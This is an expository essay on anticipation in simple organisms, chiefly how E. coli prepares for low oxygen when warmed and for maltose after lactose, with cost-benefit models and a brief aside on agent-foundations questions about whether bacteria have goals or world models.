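# Anticipation in simple organisms and where goal-directedness begins

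## Background: how simple organisms respond to change

*Escherichia coli* is a bacterium that lives in the intestines of mammals and, between hosts, in soil and water. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008, *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*) warmed it from 25 °C to 37 °C, the temperature of a mammal's body, while keeping oxygen levels high. The cells still reduced the activity of the genes they use for breathing oxygen.

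When the bacterium warms up, it cuts back on breathing oxygen, a good way to get energy, while oxygen is still available. This response makes more sense given how the bacterium enters a host, though it would look like a mistake if the cell only reacted to changes that had already reached it. A swallowed cell warms up immediately, in the mouth, and loses its oxygen later, on the way to the gut. Warmth is a cue, meaning a condition the cell can sense now that carries information about a later one. Anticipation here means a response to a present cue that benefits the cell only because of a later event the cue tends to precede. A reactive response, by contrast, is triggered by the change it deals with.

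Biologists have reported anticipation in many organisms that have no brain, including some that have no neurons. People disagree about whether such organisms have goals, or anything that deserves to be called a model of their world. They also disagree about whether these abilities begin at a definite point or increase gradually. This second disagreement also interests people who worry about AI, because a definite point might serve as a warning sign.

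### How a cell switches genes on and off

A gene is a stretch of DNA that specifies a protein. To make the protein, the cell copies the gene into messenger RNA (transcription), and then molecular machines called ribosomes link amino acids in the order the copy specifies (translation). Cells control this process mostly at transcription, using proteins called transcription factors that attach to the DNA near a gene and either block or promote copying.

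The textbook case is the set of *lac* genes, which *E. coli* needs to digest the sugar lactose. Baker, Griffiths and Nicklin explain in *Transcription* that a repressor protein normally sits on the DNA and blocks these genes. When lactose is present, its by-product allolactose lifts the block by sticking to the repressor, and this binding is all that the "sensing" involves.

Oxygen acts on genes in much the same way. One transcription factor involved, FNR, contains a cluster of iron and sulphur atoms that is stable only when oxygen is absent. When the cluster is intact, FNR molecules pair up, attach to DNA and change the activity of the genes there. *Metabolic Engineering of Escherichia coli for Production of Mixed-Acid Fermentation End Products* describes a second system, which uses two proteins, ArcB and ArcA. ArcB is a sensor in the cell membrane that certain oxidised molecules keep inactive.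 When that inhibition lifts, ArcB picks up a phosphate group, which passes through several stages to ArcA. ArcA then represses the genes for respiration and activates those for fermentation, which needs no oxygen.

The genes under this control include those for two versions of the enzyme that passes electrons to oxygen at the end of respiration. According to *Agent-Based Modeling of Oxygen-Responsive Transcription Factors in Escherichia coli*, Cyo predominates where oxygen is abundant and conserves more energy, while Cyd can capture oxygen even at nanomolar concentrations. In the warmed cultures, expression of the Cyo genes fell and expression of the Cyd genes rose, as would happen if oxygen were running out. Neither system, as described above, involves temperature, so something else must connect temperature to these genes.

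### Why a late response is costly

Cells can make a single protein molecule quickly. BioNumbers' *Transcription and translation rates* gives about 45 bases per second for transcription in *E. coli* and about 15 amino acids per second for translation. A protein of 300 amino acids needs 900 bases of messenger RNA, so each step takes around 20 seconds.

The trouble is that one molecule is rarely enough. Suppose a cell starts making a stable protein at a constant rate β, and the protein disappears only by dilution as the cell grows, at rate α. The concentration x then obeys

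dx/dt = β − αx, which gives x(t) = (β/α)(1 − e^(−αt)).

When a cell starts making a stable protein, the protein reaches half its final level after a time ln 2/α, where α is the cell's growth rate. This is also the time the cell takes to double in size. *Negative autoregulation speeds the response times of transcription networks* (Rosenfeld, Elowitz and Alon, 2002) measured this with artificial gene circuits in *E. coli* and found the predicted delay of one cell cycle, which is 20 to 40 minutes in a rich medium. Likewise, when a cell stops making a stable protein, the protein's concentration takes one cell cycle to fall by half. So a bacterium that waits for the oxygen to go before it changes its enzymes will spend about a generation with too few of the new ones and too many of the old.

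Cells do not keep every response ready all the time because making protein takes a lot of energy. Translation uses an estimated 30 to 50 percent of a dividing cell's energy, and *Hsp70-associated chaperones have a critical role in buffering protein production costs* cites work in which bacteria stopped growing once unneeded protein reached 30 percent of the total. Even so, cells make a fair amount of protein that has no apparent immediate use. Price, Wetmore and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression*, found that in *E. coli* growing on glucose, genes with no detectable benefit accounted for 31 percent of protein production, or about 22 percent after a correction for genes that can stand in for one another. Most of that production came from genes that matter in other conditions. (This does not contradict the 30 percent limit, which concerns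 surplus protein forced on the cell on top of its normal output.) Being unprepared for a change can harm a cell, but staying prepared uses energy, so a reliable cue for when to prepare is valuable.

### Feedback and homeostasis

Homeostasis, the maintenance of a steady internal state, is the standard explanation of how cells cope with change. It works by negative feedback, in which a departure from a set level triggers a response that reduces it. A thermostat does this with room temperature, and a bacterium in salty water does it by making compounds that protect it from losing water. Deans (2021), in *Biological Prescience*, points out that this process is inherently reactive because it starts only after a departure has occurred.

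Feedback can make a reactive system faster. Many transcription factors repress their own genes, which lets production start at a high rate and slow as the protein accumulates. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that this arrangement cut the delay from one cell cycle to about a fifth of one, and it occurs in over 40 percent of the transcription factors known in *E. coli*. But the response still begins when the trouble does, and the cell can remove the remaining delay only by responding to something earlier.

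### What a lineage can store

A bacterium that enters a mouth for the first time cannot have learned from its own experience that oxygen will soon drop.

Through natural selection, a population's DNA can come to reflect the order of events in the outside world, even though no individual cell learns it. Random mutations alter which conditions affect which genes. Most of these changes are useless or harmful, but occasionally one connects warmth to the respiratory genes. If the cells that carry it get a head start in the gut, they leave more descendants and the connection spreads.

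Tagkopoulos and colleagues showed in a computer simulation that this can happen from a random start. Their simulated organisms had networks of genes and proteins that mutated at random. Each organism also had a pathway for harvesting food that took energy to run, so it did well only if it ran the pathway when food was there. In one difficult environment, food appeared shortly after either of two signals came on alone, but not after both came on together. For the first 1,100 rounds, no organism coped reliably. The population later evolved a good but unstable solution, lost it, and reached the best one only after a gene was accidentally duplicated.

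The winning network had 31 connections, of which 11 were essential. It keeps time using a protein that the cell makes in response to the first signal. This protein switches on the gene for the harvesting protein but blocks the last step in activating it. When the signal ends, the blocking protein decays quickly, and the stockpiled harvesting protein becomes active just as the food arrives. The blocking protein's decay rate sets the length of the wait. If both signals come on together, they disable the proteins that would have started the process.

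That shows what selection can do, but not how often it does it. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* describes a systematic search in another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*. If condition A serves as a cue for condition B, genes needed only in B should already be more active in A. Two of the 203 pairs of growth conditions passed the statistical test. In the stronger of the two, growth on amino acids seemed to "anticipate" growth on gelatin, but the researchers suspected that the bacterium could not tell the two foods apart. A lineage can evolve to anticipate only sequences of conditions it has encountered, so pairs of laboratory conditions may be a harsh test. Still, the result is a good reason not to interpret every odd pattern of gene activity as anticipation.

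### What an individual can learn

Learning within one lifetime is a different process, and most of its vocabulary comes from Ivan Pavlov's experiments on dogs. A dog salivates at food without training, so food is called the *unconditioned stimulus* and salivating at it the *unconditioned response*. A bell doesn't make the dog salivate at first, but if the experimenter repeatedly rings it just before feeding the dog, the dog comes to salivate at the bell alone. The bell is now a *conditioned stimulus*, and salivating at it is a *conditioned response*. If the experimenter then repeatedly rings the bell without feeding the dog, the response fades, which psychologists call *extinction*.

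Associative learning is a change in the response to one stimulus, such as a bell, caused by its pairing with another, such as food. Experimenters need to show that the pairing caused the change, because repeated stimulation can make an animal more responsive to everything (*sensitisation*) without linking the bell to food. Careful experimenters therefore train a second group with the same number of bells and the same amount of food, but at unrelated times. In *habituation*, which is simpler still, the response to a repeated harmless stimulus declines for reasons other than fatigue.

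Writers on microbes often use words such as "learning" and "intelligence". Tagkopoulos and colleagues call the link between warmth and oxygen in *E. coli* a case of associative learning, and *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* describes the species as indirectly "trained" by millions of years of passing through intestines. In *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms*, Westerhoff, Brooks and colleagues (2014) go further and suggest that all life shows some features of intelligence if the definition leaves out "human" and "brain".

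The analogy with Pavlov's dogs is fair up to a point, but it obscures whether the anticipation is inherited or learned, which is easy to test. If an individual that has never met the sequence of events responds to the cue, the anticipation is inherited. If only individuals with experience of the pairing respond, it is learned. Pavlov's dogs learned the association during their own lives, and their puppies would have had to learn it too. A newly divided *E. coli* already has the connection between warmth and respiration, and it cannot lose that connection just because the last few warm spells brought no drop in oxygen. Changing it takes mutation and selection over generations.

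### The organisms

Most of the evidence comes from a small group of species, some with no nervous system and some with a very simple one.

- *E. coli* has about 4,000 genes and is the most studied bacterium of all, by a count that ASM's *What is a Model Organism?* (2025) reports.
- Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, is a single-celled fungus with about 6,000 genes.
- Cyanobacteria are bacteria that live by photosynthesis, and some of them keep a daily clock.
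- Ciliates, such as *Stentor* and *Paramecium*, are large single cells that swim and feed by beating tiny hairs.
- The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is one giant cell with many nuclei, which creeps over surfaces as a network of tubes.
- Sea anemones and jellyfish have neurons, spread through the body in nets, but no central brain.
- Flatworms have a small brain, and some species can regrow it after losing their heads.
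- *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm a millimetre long, with 302 neurons in its usual form.

The number of genes an organism has is a poor guide to how it responds to change. *SnapShot* (Moran, Phillips and Milo, 2010) lists about 20,000 protein-coding genes for both *C. elegans* and humans.

### Where the question comes from

Attempts to sort organisms by whether they predict go back at least to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Their paper with Rosenblueth, a physiologist, became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

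The paper classifies behaviour through a series of two-way divisions. Active behaviour is purposeful or random, purposeful behaviour runs with or without feedback from the goal, and behaviour with feedback is predictive or non-predictive. A cat chasing a mouse is predictive because it runs to where the mouse is going to be. The amoeba is an example of non-predictive behaviour because it "merely follows the source to which it reacts". According to the paper, there was no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source.

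*E. coli*'s response to warmth fits poorly into the 1943 scheme of Rosenblueth and colleagues. They define prediction as extrapolating a path through space, so even a bloodhound following a scent trail does not qualify. They also treat prediction as a type of behaviour with feedback, but no signal from falling oxygen guides the warmed bacterium, because the oxygen has not fallen yet. Its response is closest to the branch without feedback, which includes a frog that strikes at a fly without correcting its movement on the way. The scheme does not divide that branch into predictive and non-predictive behaviour.

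The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen instead defined anticipation by what happens inside the organism. In Deans's summary, his book *Anticipatory Systems* (1985) defines an anticipatory system as one whose current state depends on a future state, and says this occurs when the system contains a model of itself that runs faster than real time. Deans explains that the model's forecast uses only information about the past and present and can be wrong, so the future does not cause the present. The requirement for a model is harder to meet, because a gene that responds to warmth does not obviously contain anything that runs ahead of events.

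More recently, the bacterium has been discussed in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to work out what an agent is in general. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, the researcher John Wentworth said that biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model and making decisions, but the models they write down are simple dynamical systems with a few feedback loops. He said nobody has a good way to get from these models to the biologists' description. In *The Plan*, an outline of his research priorities, he asks whether an *E. coli* is an agent and whether it has a world model or a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). He wants an answer that covers bacteria because he expects a theory fitted to one kind of neural network to fail on the next.

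His short essay *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* turns this into an exercise in which the reader puts some *E. coli* under a microscope, finds four or five cells, and must satisfy their values. In his view, helping them reproduce as fast as possible does not count, because evolution selected for reproduction, whereas the cells carry only fixed approximations to it.

One reader objected that a person can look at slightly wiser versions of herself and say which she would rather become, while a bacterium cannot even begin this process. The reply was that people who cannot analyse the values of a single cell probably cannot check whether the process leads to a good outcome for humans either. Another reader rejected the premise, arguing that a function that returns what a system desires should be undefined for a bacterium, and that imagining otherwise may only take you further from understanding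 desire.

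## What counts as anticipation, and when it pays

Experiments can show whether a bacterium anticipates, though the question of whether it has values may have no answer. An anticipatory response benefits the organism only because of the later event, so the response should be wasted when that event never comes.

Biologists often start looking for anticipation when a response seems wrong for the conditions. Brunke and Hube (2014), in *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections*, give the example of a microbe that switches on its iron-gathering system when iron is abundant. But such a response may be useless, and some responses that do help later are not anticipation.

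Memory of a past condition is one of these. Yeast cells that move from glucose to another sugar stop growing for a while as they adjust, but the pause is shorter if their ancestors made the same switch a few generations earlier (Vermeersch, Cool and colleagues, 2022, *Do microbes have a memory?*). For instance, enzymes for using galactose pass from mother to daughter cells and may still be present when galactose returns. These cells are ready for a condition that their recent ancestors met, whereas an anticipating cell prepares for a condition different from the one it is in.

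Some cases are borderline. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* reports that microbes can use a low or falling level of a preferred nutrient as a cue that it will run out. Preparing in response to this cue meets the definition of anticipation, because the cell gains nothing from it until the nutrient is gone. But the cue and the event are two stages of a single change, so one could also fairly call the response an early reaction.

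### Five ways to wire a response

*Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (Mitchell, 2009), a doctoral thesis on yeast and *E. coli*, compares five strategies for dealing with two conditions, S1 and S2, where S1 normally comes first. R1 is the response that copes with S1, and R2 is the one that copes with S2.

| Strategy | What S1 switches on | What S2 switches on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct regulation | R1 | R2 |
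| Overlapping stress response | R1, including a core shared with R2 | R2, including the same core |
| Stochastic switching | R1 or R2, at random | R1 or R2, at random |
| Symmetric association | R1 and R2 | R1 and R2 |
| Asymmetric conditioning | R1 and R2 | R2 only |

Direct regulation is the ordinary reactive case, like the *lac* genes responding to lactose. In an overlapping stress response, each stress switches on its own genes plus a common set that helps with all of them. Yeast has a response of this type, which is easy to mistake for anticipation. For example, heat switches on yeast genes that protect against oxidative stress, which is damage by reactive forms of oxygen. These genes may be preparing the cell for oxidative stress to come, or they may be dealing with damage that has already begun, since heat also makes cells produce reactive oxygen. *Thoughts on the evolution of Core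 Environmental Responses in yeasts* finds the second explanation insufficient, because heat does not switch on the oxidative stress response in the yeast *Candida albicans*.

Stochastic switching needs no cue. Cells alternate between states at random, so some are ready when conditions change. This strategy, called bet hedging, works at the level of the population, even though most cells may be in the wrong state at any moment.

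Mitchell's example of symmetric association is in *E. coli*, where warmth affects the genes for coping with low oxygen and low oxygen affects the genes for coping with warmth. Only the first effect makes sense as anticipation, because a bacterium that has reached the oxygen-poor part of the gut is already warm and gains nothing by preparing for warmth.

In asymmetric conditioning, the early condition switches on both responses and the late condition switches on only its own, so the wiring reflects the order of events. Mitchell argues that *E. coli* responds this way to lactose and maltose, which it meets in that order in the gut. Biologists now call this kind of anticipation "adaptive prediction", a term that appears in the title of the journal version of the work, *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, by Mitchell, Romano and colleagues.

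### Three tests for an evolved anticipation

A wiring diagram can't show why a connection exists. The one from S1 to R2 might be a harmless accident, so Mitchell proposes three further tests.

**Direction.** Cells exposed to S1 first should do better under S2 than unprepared cells, but exposure to S2 first should not help cells under S1. This pattern rules out general toughening, in which any stress hardens a cell against any other. It also counts against shared damage, since two stresses that do the same harm should each protect against the other. However, if R1 happens to include everything S2 requires, but R2 lacks something S1 requires, S1 will protect against S2 and not the reverse, even in a lineage that has never met the two in sequence.

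**Specificity.** Only the natural cue should prepare the cell for S2. If another sugar or stress that did not precede S2 in the organism's history works just as well, the benefit probably comes from better nutrition or a general stress response.

**Switching on R2 during S1 should be a burden at the time.** If R2 is already useful during S1, the response is reactive, and if it is harmless, selection may simply never have removed it. If cells cope with S1 just as well after an experimenter deletes the R2 genes, the genes are unnecessary during S1, but switching them on isn't necessarily harmful. Another test is to grow a population for hundreds of generations with S1 but never S2, and see whether S1 stops triggering R2.

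Researchers disagree about whether the loss of an anticipatory response shows that the response reduced fitness. When *E. coli* evolved with lactose alone, its maltose genes stopped responding to lactose, and *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* takes this as a sign that the response was harmful. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion* concludes only that the unneeded response was "neutral or costly" in the similar loss of the link between warmth and oxygen. Mutations can break a connection that selection no longer maintains, even if the connection does no harm. Harm becomes the more likely explanation when several separate populations quickly lose the same connection.

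### The cost-benefit condition

Suppose S1 has just arrived, and S2 will follow with probability p. Being ready for S2 is worth b to the cell, and preparing costs c whether or not S2 comes. With probability p the cell gains b − c, and with probability 1 − p it loses c. Its average gain from preparing is

p(b − c) − (1 − p)c = pb − c,

so preparing pays when pb > c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that oxygen falls after 60 percent of warm spells, that being ready adds 10 units of growth when it does, and that preparing reduces growth by 3 units either way. The average gain from preparing is 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 units per warm spell. The average gain would be zero if oxygen fell after only 30 percent of warm spells.

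This simple version understates the harm of false alarms. When S2 arrives, the prepared cell has made extra proteins only during its head start, because from then on the reactive cell has to make the same proteins. When S2 doesn't arrive, the prepared cell keeps making unneeded proteins for as long as the cue lasts. If a false alarm loses the cell 9 units in the example, the average gain drops to 0.6 × (10 − 3) − 0.4 × 9 = 0.6, and the cue must be right 56 percent of the time for the cell to break even.

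*Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* found the same pattern in simulations where parents prepare their offspring for the conditions ahead. When preparation carried no fitness penalty, it evolved even if the cue was barely informative. The larger the penalty, the more reliable the cue had to be. Conditions also had to change slowly enough that the parents' cue was still informative when the offspring developed, but quickly enough that the two generations faced different conditions.

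Deans writes that anticipation is most favourable when responses are slow and the environment is highly uncertain. This is compatible with the need for a reliable cue if "uncertain" means hard to predict without the cue. If S2 came at regular times that a cell could track, the cell would not need S1.

### How much warning is best

Mitchell's thesis also contains a fuller model that follows growth over time. *A mathematical model for adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell and Pilpel, 2011) addresses the same problem. In the thesis, the protein needed for S2 builds up gradually because growth dilutes it at rate α. A cell that starts making the protein at the cue, a delay D before S2 arrives, has a fraction 1 − e^(−αD) of the full level when S2 arrives. A reactive cell has none at that point and slowly catches up. Summed over time, the prepared cell's lead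 is (1 − e^(−αD))/α.

Let κ be the increase in growth rate that a full level of the protein brings during S2, η the decrease in growth rate while the cell is making it, and T the length of a false alarm. The average gain from preparing is then

p[(κ/α)(1 − e^(−αD)) − ηD] − (1 − p)ηT.

The benefit levels off as the delay grows, since a cell can't be more than fully prepared, but the harm keeps rising. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives a best delay of log₂(κ/η) generations. If the benefit rate is four times the harm rate, the best warning is two generations long. At that ratio, a warning of more than about 5.7 generations would do the cell more harm than good, even with a perfectly reliable cue. A very short warning is also hardly worth acting on if the cue is unreliable, because it leaves little time to prepare while false alarms do just as much harm.

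All this assumes that the cell starts preparing as soon as the cue appears. A cell that can measure time could start later.

It could also prepare partially. Mitchell uses a cost curve, based on earlier work on the *lac* genes, that gets steeper as production rises. On that curve, making the protein at half the full rate has about 30 percent of the full cost but brings half the benefit, so partial preparation can be worthwhile when full preparation isn't. As the delay lengthens or the benefit shrinks relative to the cost, the best strategy in the model shifts from full preparation to partial preparation, and then to waiting for S2.

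Mitchell tested the model on the *lac* genes. An artificial chemical switched them on in one *E. coli* culture up to 30 minutes before lactose arrived, while a control culture received the chemical and the lactose together. Two and a half hours after adding the lactose, Mitchell compared the population sizes. The model's predictions fitted well, with every harm and benefit measured separately and no free parameters. One harm was specific to lactose. Cells that already have the transporter take in too much of the sugar when it arrives, which weakens the voltage across their membranes. Lactose always followed the chemical, so the experiment tested the value of a head start but not the effect of an unreliable cue.

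### When waiting or bet hedging does better

If a cell can respond quickly to S2, or survive it comfortably while adjusting, b is small and waiting is better. Vermeersch and colleagues point out that a cell has to keep making sensors and signalling proteins to detect a cue, so anticipating a rare cue may use more resources than it saves. Anticipation that was once useful can also become harmful when the environment changes. Baliga Lab's *Adaptive Prediction* notes that *E. coli* can lose its anticipation of low oxygen after only a few hundred generations in a new environment.

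Bet hedging does well when a change is too sudden and severe to wait for, and nothing reliable precedes it that would make anticipation possible. In another example with invented numbers, a population lives through a series of rounds, each with a 10 percent chance of a stress that arrives without warning and kills every unprepared cell. Unprepared cells double in a calm round, while prepared cells hold their numbers whether or not the stress comes. A population with no prepared cells grows fastest until the first stress wipes it out, while one with only prepared cells survives forever but never grows.

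Now let a fraction x of the cells be prepared at random in each round. The population multiplies by 2 − x in a calm round and by x in a stressful one. Because growth multiplies from round to round, the quantity to maximise is the average logarithm,

0.9 ln(2 − x) + 0.1 ln x,

which is greatest at x = 0.2. With a fifth of its cells prepared, the population grows by a typical factor of about 1.45 per round. A free and perfect warning would raise this to about 1.87, because every cell could then prepare when it needed to and only then.

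The best fraction depends on how often the stress comes, so a population that has evolved it carries, in a sense, information about the future. For this reason *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure of a changing environment* counts bet hedging as a form of prediction. It is still worth distinguishing from anticipation, because hedging cells, unlike anticipating cells, behave the same way just before a stress as at any other time.

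A population might combine the two. Mitchell suggests that a cue could trigger variation, with some cells preparing fully, others partially and others not at all. Detecting this requires measurements on single cells, because a whole culture can give the same reading whether every cell is half prepared or half the cells are fully prepared.

### A sign of what is coming, or of where the cell is

When *E. coli* warms up, the warmth might indicate that oxygen will soon fall, or that the cell is inside a mammal. The second is a fact about the present, although the cell cannot sense it directly. *Probabilistic adaptation in changing microbial environments* similarly treats adaptation in the gut as inferring a hidden process from fluctuating conditions. Nutrients there vary partly at random, but the host's diet, behaviour and physiology give the variation some structure.

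The cost-benefit condition can't separate the two readings. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of warm spells mean a gut, that oxygen falls in 90 percent of guts, and that it falls in 10 percent of other warm places. Then

p = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Selection acts on the 0.66 however we divide it, so a lineage benefits equally whether we describe its cells as recognising a gut or as expecting low oxygen.

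The wiring offers some evidence of whether a cell is anticipating a later condition or responding to the place it is in now. If warmth and low oxygen are both signs of being in a gut, it makes sense for each to switch on all the gut responses, and *E. coli* shows this symmetric pattern. Asymmetric wiring, in which the earlier condition switches on the response to the later one but not the reverse, is harder to explain as a response to a single place, because the later condition is as good a sign of that place as the earlier one. The cell could be distinguishing an upper gut from a lower gut, but preparing in the upper gut for the lower one helps only because the lower one comes next, so this explanation also involves anticipation.

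A more direct experiment would give warmed cells a second signal that never occurs in a gut. If the cells then stopped preparing for low oxygen, they would be combining evidence about where they are, which a fixed link from warmth to respiration cannot do.

The response to warmth counts as anticipation on either reading, because its benefit depends on oxygen falling later. Which reading is correct matters for the stronger claim that the cell in some way represents the future.

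### With a model or without one

Robert Rosen built that stronger claim into his definition, which requires an anticipatory system to contain a predictive model of itself or its environment. Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, gives the usual formal version:

S(t + 1) = F(S(t), S*(t + 1)).

An anticipatory system's next state depends on its present state, S(t), and on S*(t + 1), its own prediction of the next one. Chrisley adds that the prediction must cause the change. If the equation only had to describe the system, a stone would count as anticipatory whenever an observer chose to see it that way.

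Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling* that the model Rosen requires for anticipation need not be a separate representation and can consist in the way the whole organism is organised. They point out that signals inside a cell take milliseconds to seconds and gene regulation takes minutes, while surrounding conditions change over minutes to hours or longer, so the cell's chemistry can run ahead of its environment. Speed alone seems too easy a standard. In their own account, Rosen also requires changes in the model to correspond to changes in the thing it models, and a single link from warmth to respiration contains very little that could correspond to anything.

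Other theorists deny that anticipation needs a model. Daniel Dubois called anticipation *weak* if it relies on a model and *strong* if it arises from the system's own dynamics. Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, explain the difference with a baseball player running to catch a fly ball. The player could calculate from the ball's speed and angle where it will land and run there, or could keep adjusting pace so that the ball's image rises at a constant speed in the visual field. With the second method, the player also reaches the right place at the right time, but without predicting where the ball will land.

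Their main example is mathematical. Take a system x that follows its own dynamics, and a second system y that x influences:

dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = f(y) + k[x(t) − y(t − τ)].

The term in brackets pushes y so that its state a time τ ago matches the present state of x. If it succeeds, then y(t − τ) = x(t), or equivalently y(t) = x(t + τ). So y runs ahead of x by τ, even though the equations contain no future values and y does not influence x. Experimenters have observed one laser running ahead of another in a similar arrangement. The effect breaks down if τ is too long, and when x changes course abruptly, y continues in the wrong direction for a while.

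One objection is that y contains the same function f as x, which looks like a model of x. Stepp and Turvey answer it with simulations in which the two systems have different dynamics, one chaotic and the other a simple oscillator. There y still anticipates x, so an exact copy isn't necessary. However, in their simulations with one type of chaotic system, y anticipated x better when the two had matching parameters, so the boundary between being well coupled to something and containing a model of it may not be sharp.

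A population can match its environment's timing without any cue. In *Trusting the hand that feeds*, simulated microbes that received fresh food on a fixed schedule evolved so that the dynamics of the whole system fitted the schedule. In many cases, no individual could be said to anticipate the next food delivery.

The response of *E. coli* to warmth fits neither strong nor weak anticipation well. The cell responds to temperature through a connection that selection has preserved because oxygen usually drops after warming. The known wiring includes no simulation of the trip through the gut, and the cell doesn't continuously track the oxygen level and run ahead of it, as one laser does with another.

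## Anticipation inherited through evolution in bacteria and yeast

If selection built the link between warmth and respiration in *E. coli*, selection should also be able to remove it. Tagkopoulos and colleagues first checked that the link was as specific as anticipation would require, then tried to remove it through selection.

### Warmth and oxygen, gene by gene

The researchers grew the bacterium in bioreactors, vessels that hold temperature and dissolved oxygen at chosen levels. They warmed or cooled the cultures, or switched them between plentiful oxygen and none, and measured gene activity across the whole genome. Without oxygen control, a warmed culture could actually have run short of oxygen, because water holds about a fifth less of it at 37 °C than at 25 °C and warm cells use it faster.

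To compare two responses, the researchers calculated the correlation between their changes in each gene's activity. The correlation is 1 if the changes rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. The responses to warming and oxygen loss had a correlation of 0.39. The response to oxygen loss had a correlation of only 0.11 with the response to osmotic stress, in which salty surroundings draw water out of the cell, and −0.06 with the response to ultraviolet light. So *E. coli* does not respond to every disturbance in the same way.

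Still, 0.39 is a moderate correlation. Its square is 0.15, so the response to oxygen loss accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation among genes in the response to warming. Tagkopoulos and colleagues also report that the overlap between the genes turned down in the two cases had a probability below 10⁻⁵⁸ of arising by chance. That figure probably overstates the certainty, because bacteria switch genes in groups, so the measurements are not independent.

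The identity of the shared genes is more persuasive than their number. Besides the Cyo genes, they include many genes for the citric acid cycle, the series of reactions that supplies aerobic respiration with electrons. Cooling and a rise in oxygen, which a cell meets when it leaves the body, also switch on sets of genes similar to each other.

Oxygen loss also switched on the heat-shock genes, whose proteins help a cell cope with heat damage. This half of the two-way link cannot be preparation, as explained earlier, but it fits hidden-state inference, in which the cell responds to signs of being in a gut. Soil can warm in the sun and mud can lack oxygen, so neither warmth nor a lack of oxygen alone shows that the cell is in a gut. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that the bacterium uses signals that occur together to reinforce its perception of its surroundings. However, two accidental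 cross-connections would produce the same pattern.

### The reversed environment

In the evolution experiment, a population grew in a vessel where warming came before a rise in oxygen, the reverse of what happens in a gut. Oxygen rose from zero to 21 percent forty minutes after each rise to 37 °C, and fell back to zero forty minutes after each drop to 25 °C. The length of the phases varied at random. Ordinary *E. coli* does badly in these conditions because it cuts back on aerobic respiration just before the oxygen arrives.

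The population went through 42 cycles, and large gains appeared in fewer than a hundred generations. Growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase sped up by more than 50 percent, while growth in the cold phase without oxygen hardly improved. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the responses to warming and to oxygen loss was 0.53 in the ancestor and 0.19 in the evolved strain. At 44 minutes, it was 0.39 in the ancestor and 0.06 in the evolved strain.

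The evolved strain had lost most of the link and still beat its ancestor in direct competition. Its lead in growth rate was greatest just after the oxygen arrived, when the ancestor would be least ready to use it. This is good evidence against a fixed biochemical link. If cells making heat-shock proteins could not run aerobic respiration properly, a mutant that did both would suffer, and no quick series of mutations could produce a healthy strain without the link.

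But a harmful connection should disappear in this environment whatever its origin, so the experiment doesn't show that life in the gut produced it. Tagkopoulos and colleagues accept that some other, unknown feature of the bacterium's life in the wild could be responsible. The correlation also fell towards zero without turning negative, so there is little sign that the cells came to treat warmth as a cue for *more* oxygen, which would have helped them in the new environment. And the paper describes no test of whether cells warmed before losing oxygen outgrow cells that had no warning, so the benefit of the original anticipation is inferred from the ecology.

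The simulations described earlier suggest that random mutation could have produced much harder links than this one. The delayed exclusive-or environment, where food follows either of two signals alone but not both together, was one of nine environments tested. Others required different logical combinations of signals, regular oscillations, or judging how long a signal had lasted. Organisms that produced the harvesting protein at the right times evolved in all nine environments, though not in every run.

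The exclusive-or case is hard because no single connection solves it. An organism that links the first signal directly to harvesting wastes energy whenever both signals come on. At one stage, the evolving population responded to the first signal only when the second was absent, which is half of the solution. Linking warmth to respiration is easy by comparison. The programmers controlled how long the simulated cues kept their meaning, but in nature a cue's meaning may change.

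The simulations also produced results that are less encouraging for researchers who study real cells. Removing a single connection from an evolved network usually made no noticeable difference, and standard methods for inferring a network's wiring from its behaviour had mixed success, even though the researchers could check the answers against the simulated network's known wiring.

### Lactose before maltose

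The response to warmth runs in both directions, so it does not reflect the order of events. Mitchell looked for a response that reflects this order and found one in how *E. coli* handles two sugars. According to an earlier estimate, a cell passing through the gut meets lactose about three hours before maltose.

Mitchell used strains that make a green fluorescent protein whenever a chosen set of genes is active. Lactose raised the activity of the maltose genes to an average of 37 percent of the full response. Maltose had no effect on the lactose genes, even at five times the concentration. Partial preparation is also the best response to a wait of this length in Mitchell's growth model. That prediction relies on a range of plausible values for the benefits and burdens of preparing, which nobody has measured in a real gut.

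To test whether the early response helps, Mitchell grew cells for three hours on glycerol, a poor food, either with or without lactose, then moved equal numbers from each group to maltose. After two and a half hours, the cultures first grown with lactose were about 4 percent larger. The extra food could explain some of this difference, but when the second medium contained only glycerol, the earlier lactose made a difference of just 1 percent. Maltose did not prepare cells for lactose, and neither galactose nor sucrose prepared them for maltose.

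A 3 percent advantage is small, and the statistical support for it is modest (p = 0.02). But a lineage that gained 3 percent on its rivals at every passage through a gut would double its numbers relative to theirs in about 24 passages.

The response also fades over generations when it stops being useful. Mitchell obtained three lines of *E. coli* that had spent 500 generations with plenty of lactose and no maltose. In all three, lactose now had much less effect on the maltose genes and no longer gave the cells a head start on maltose. The cells could still grow on maltose, and maltose itself still switched on the genes, so only the early response to lactose had weakened.

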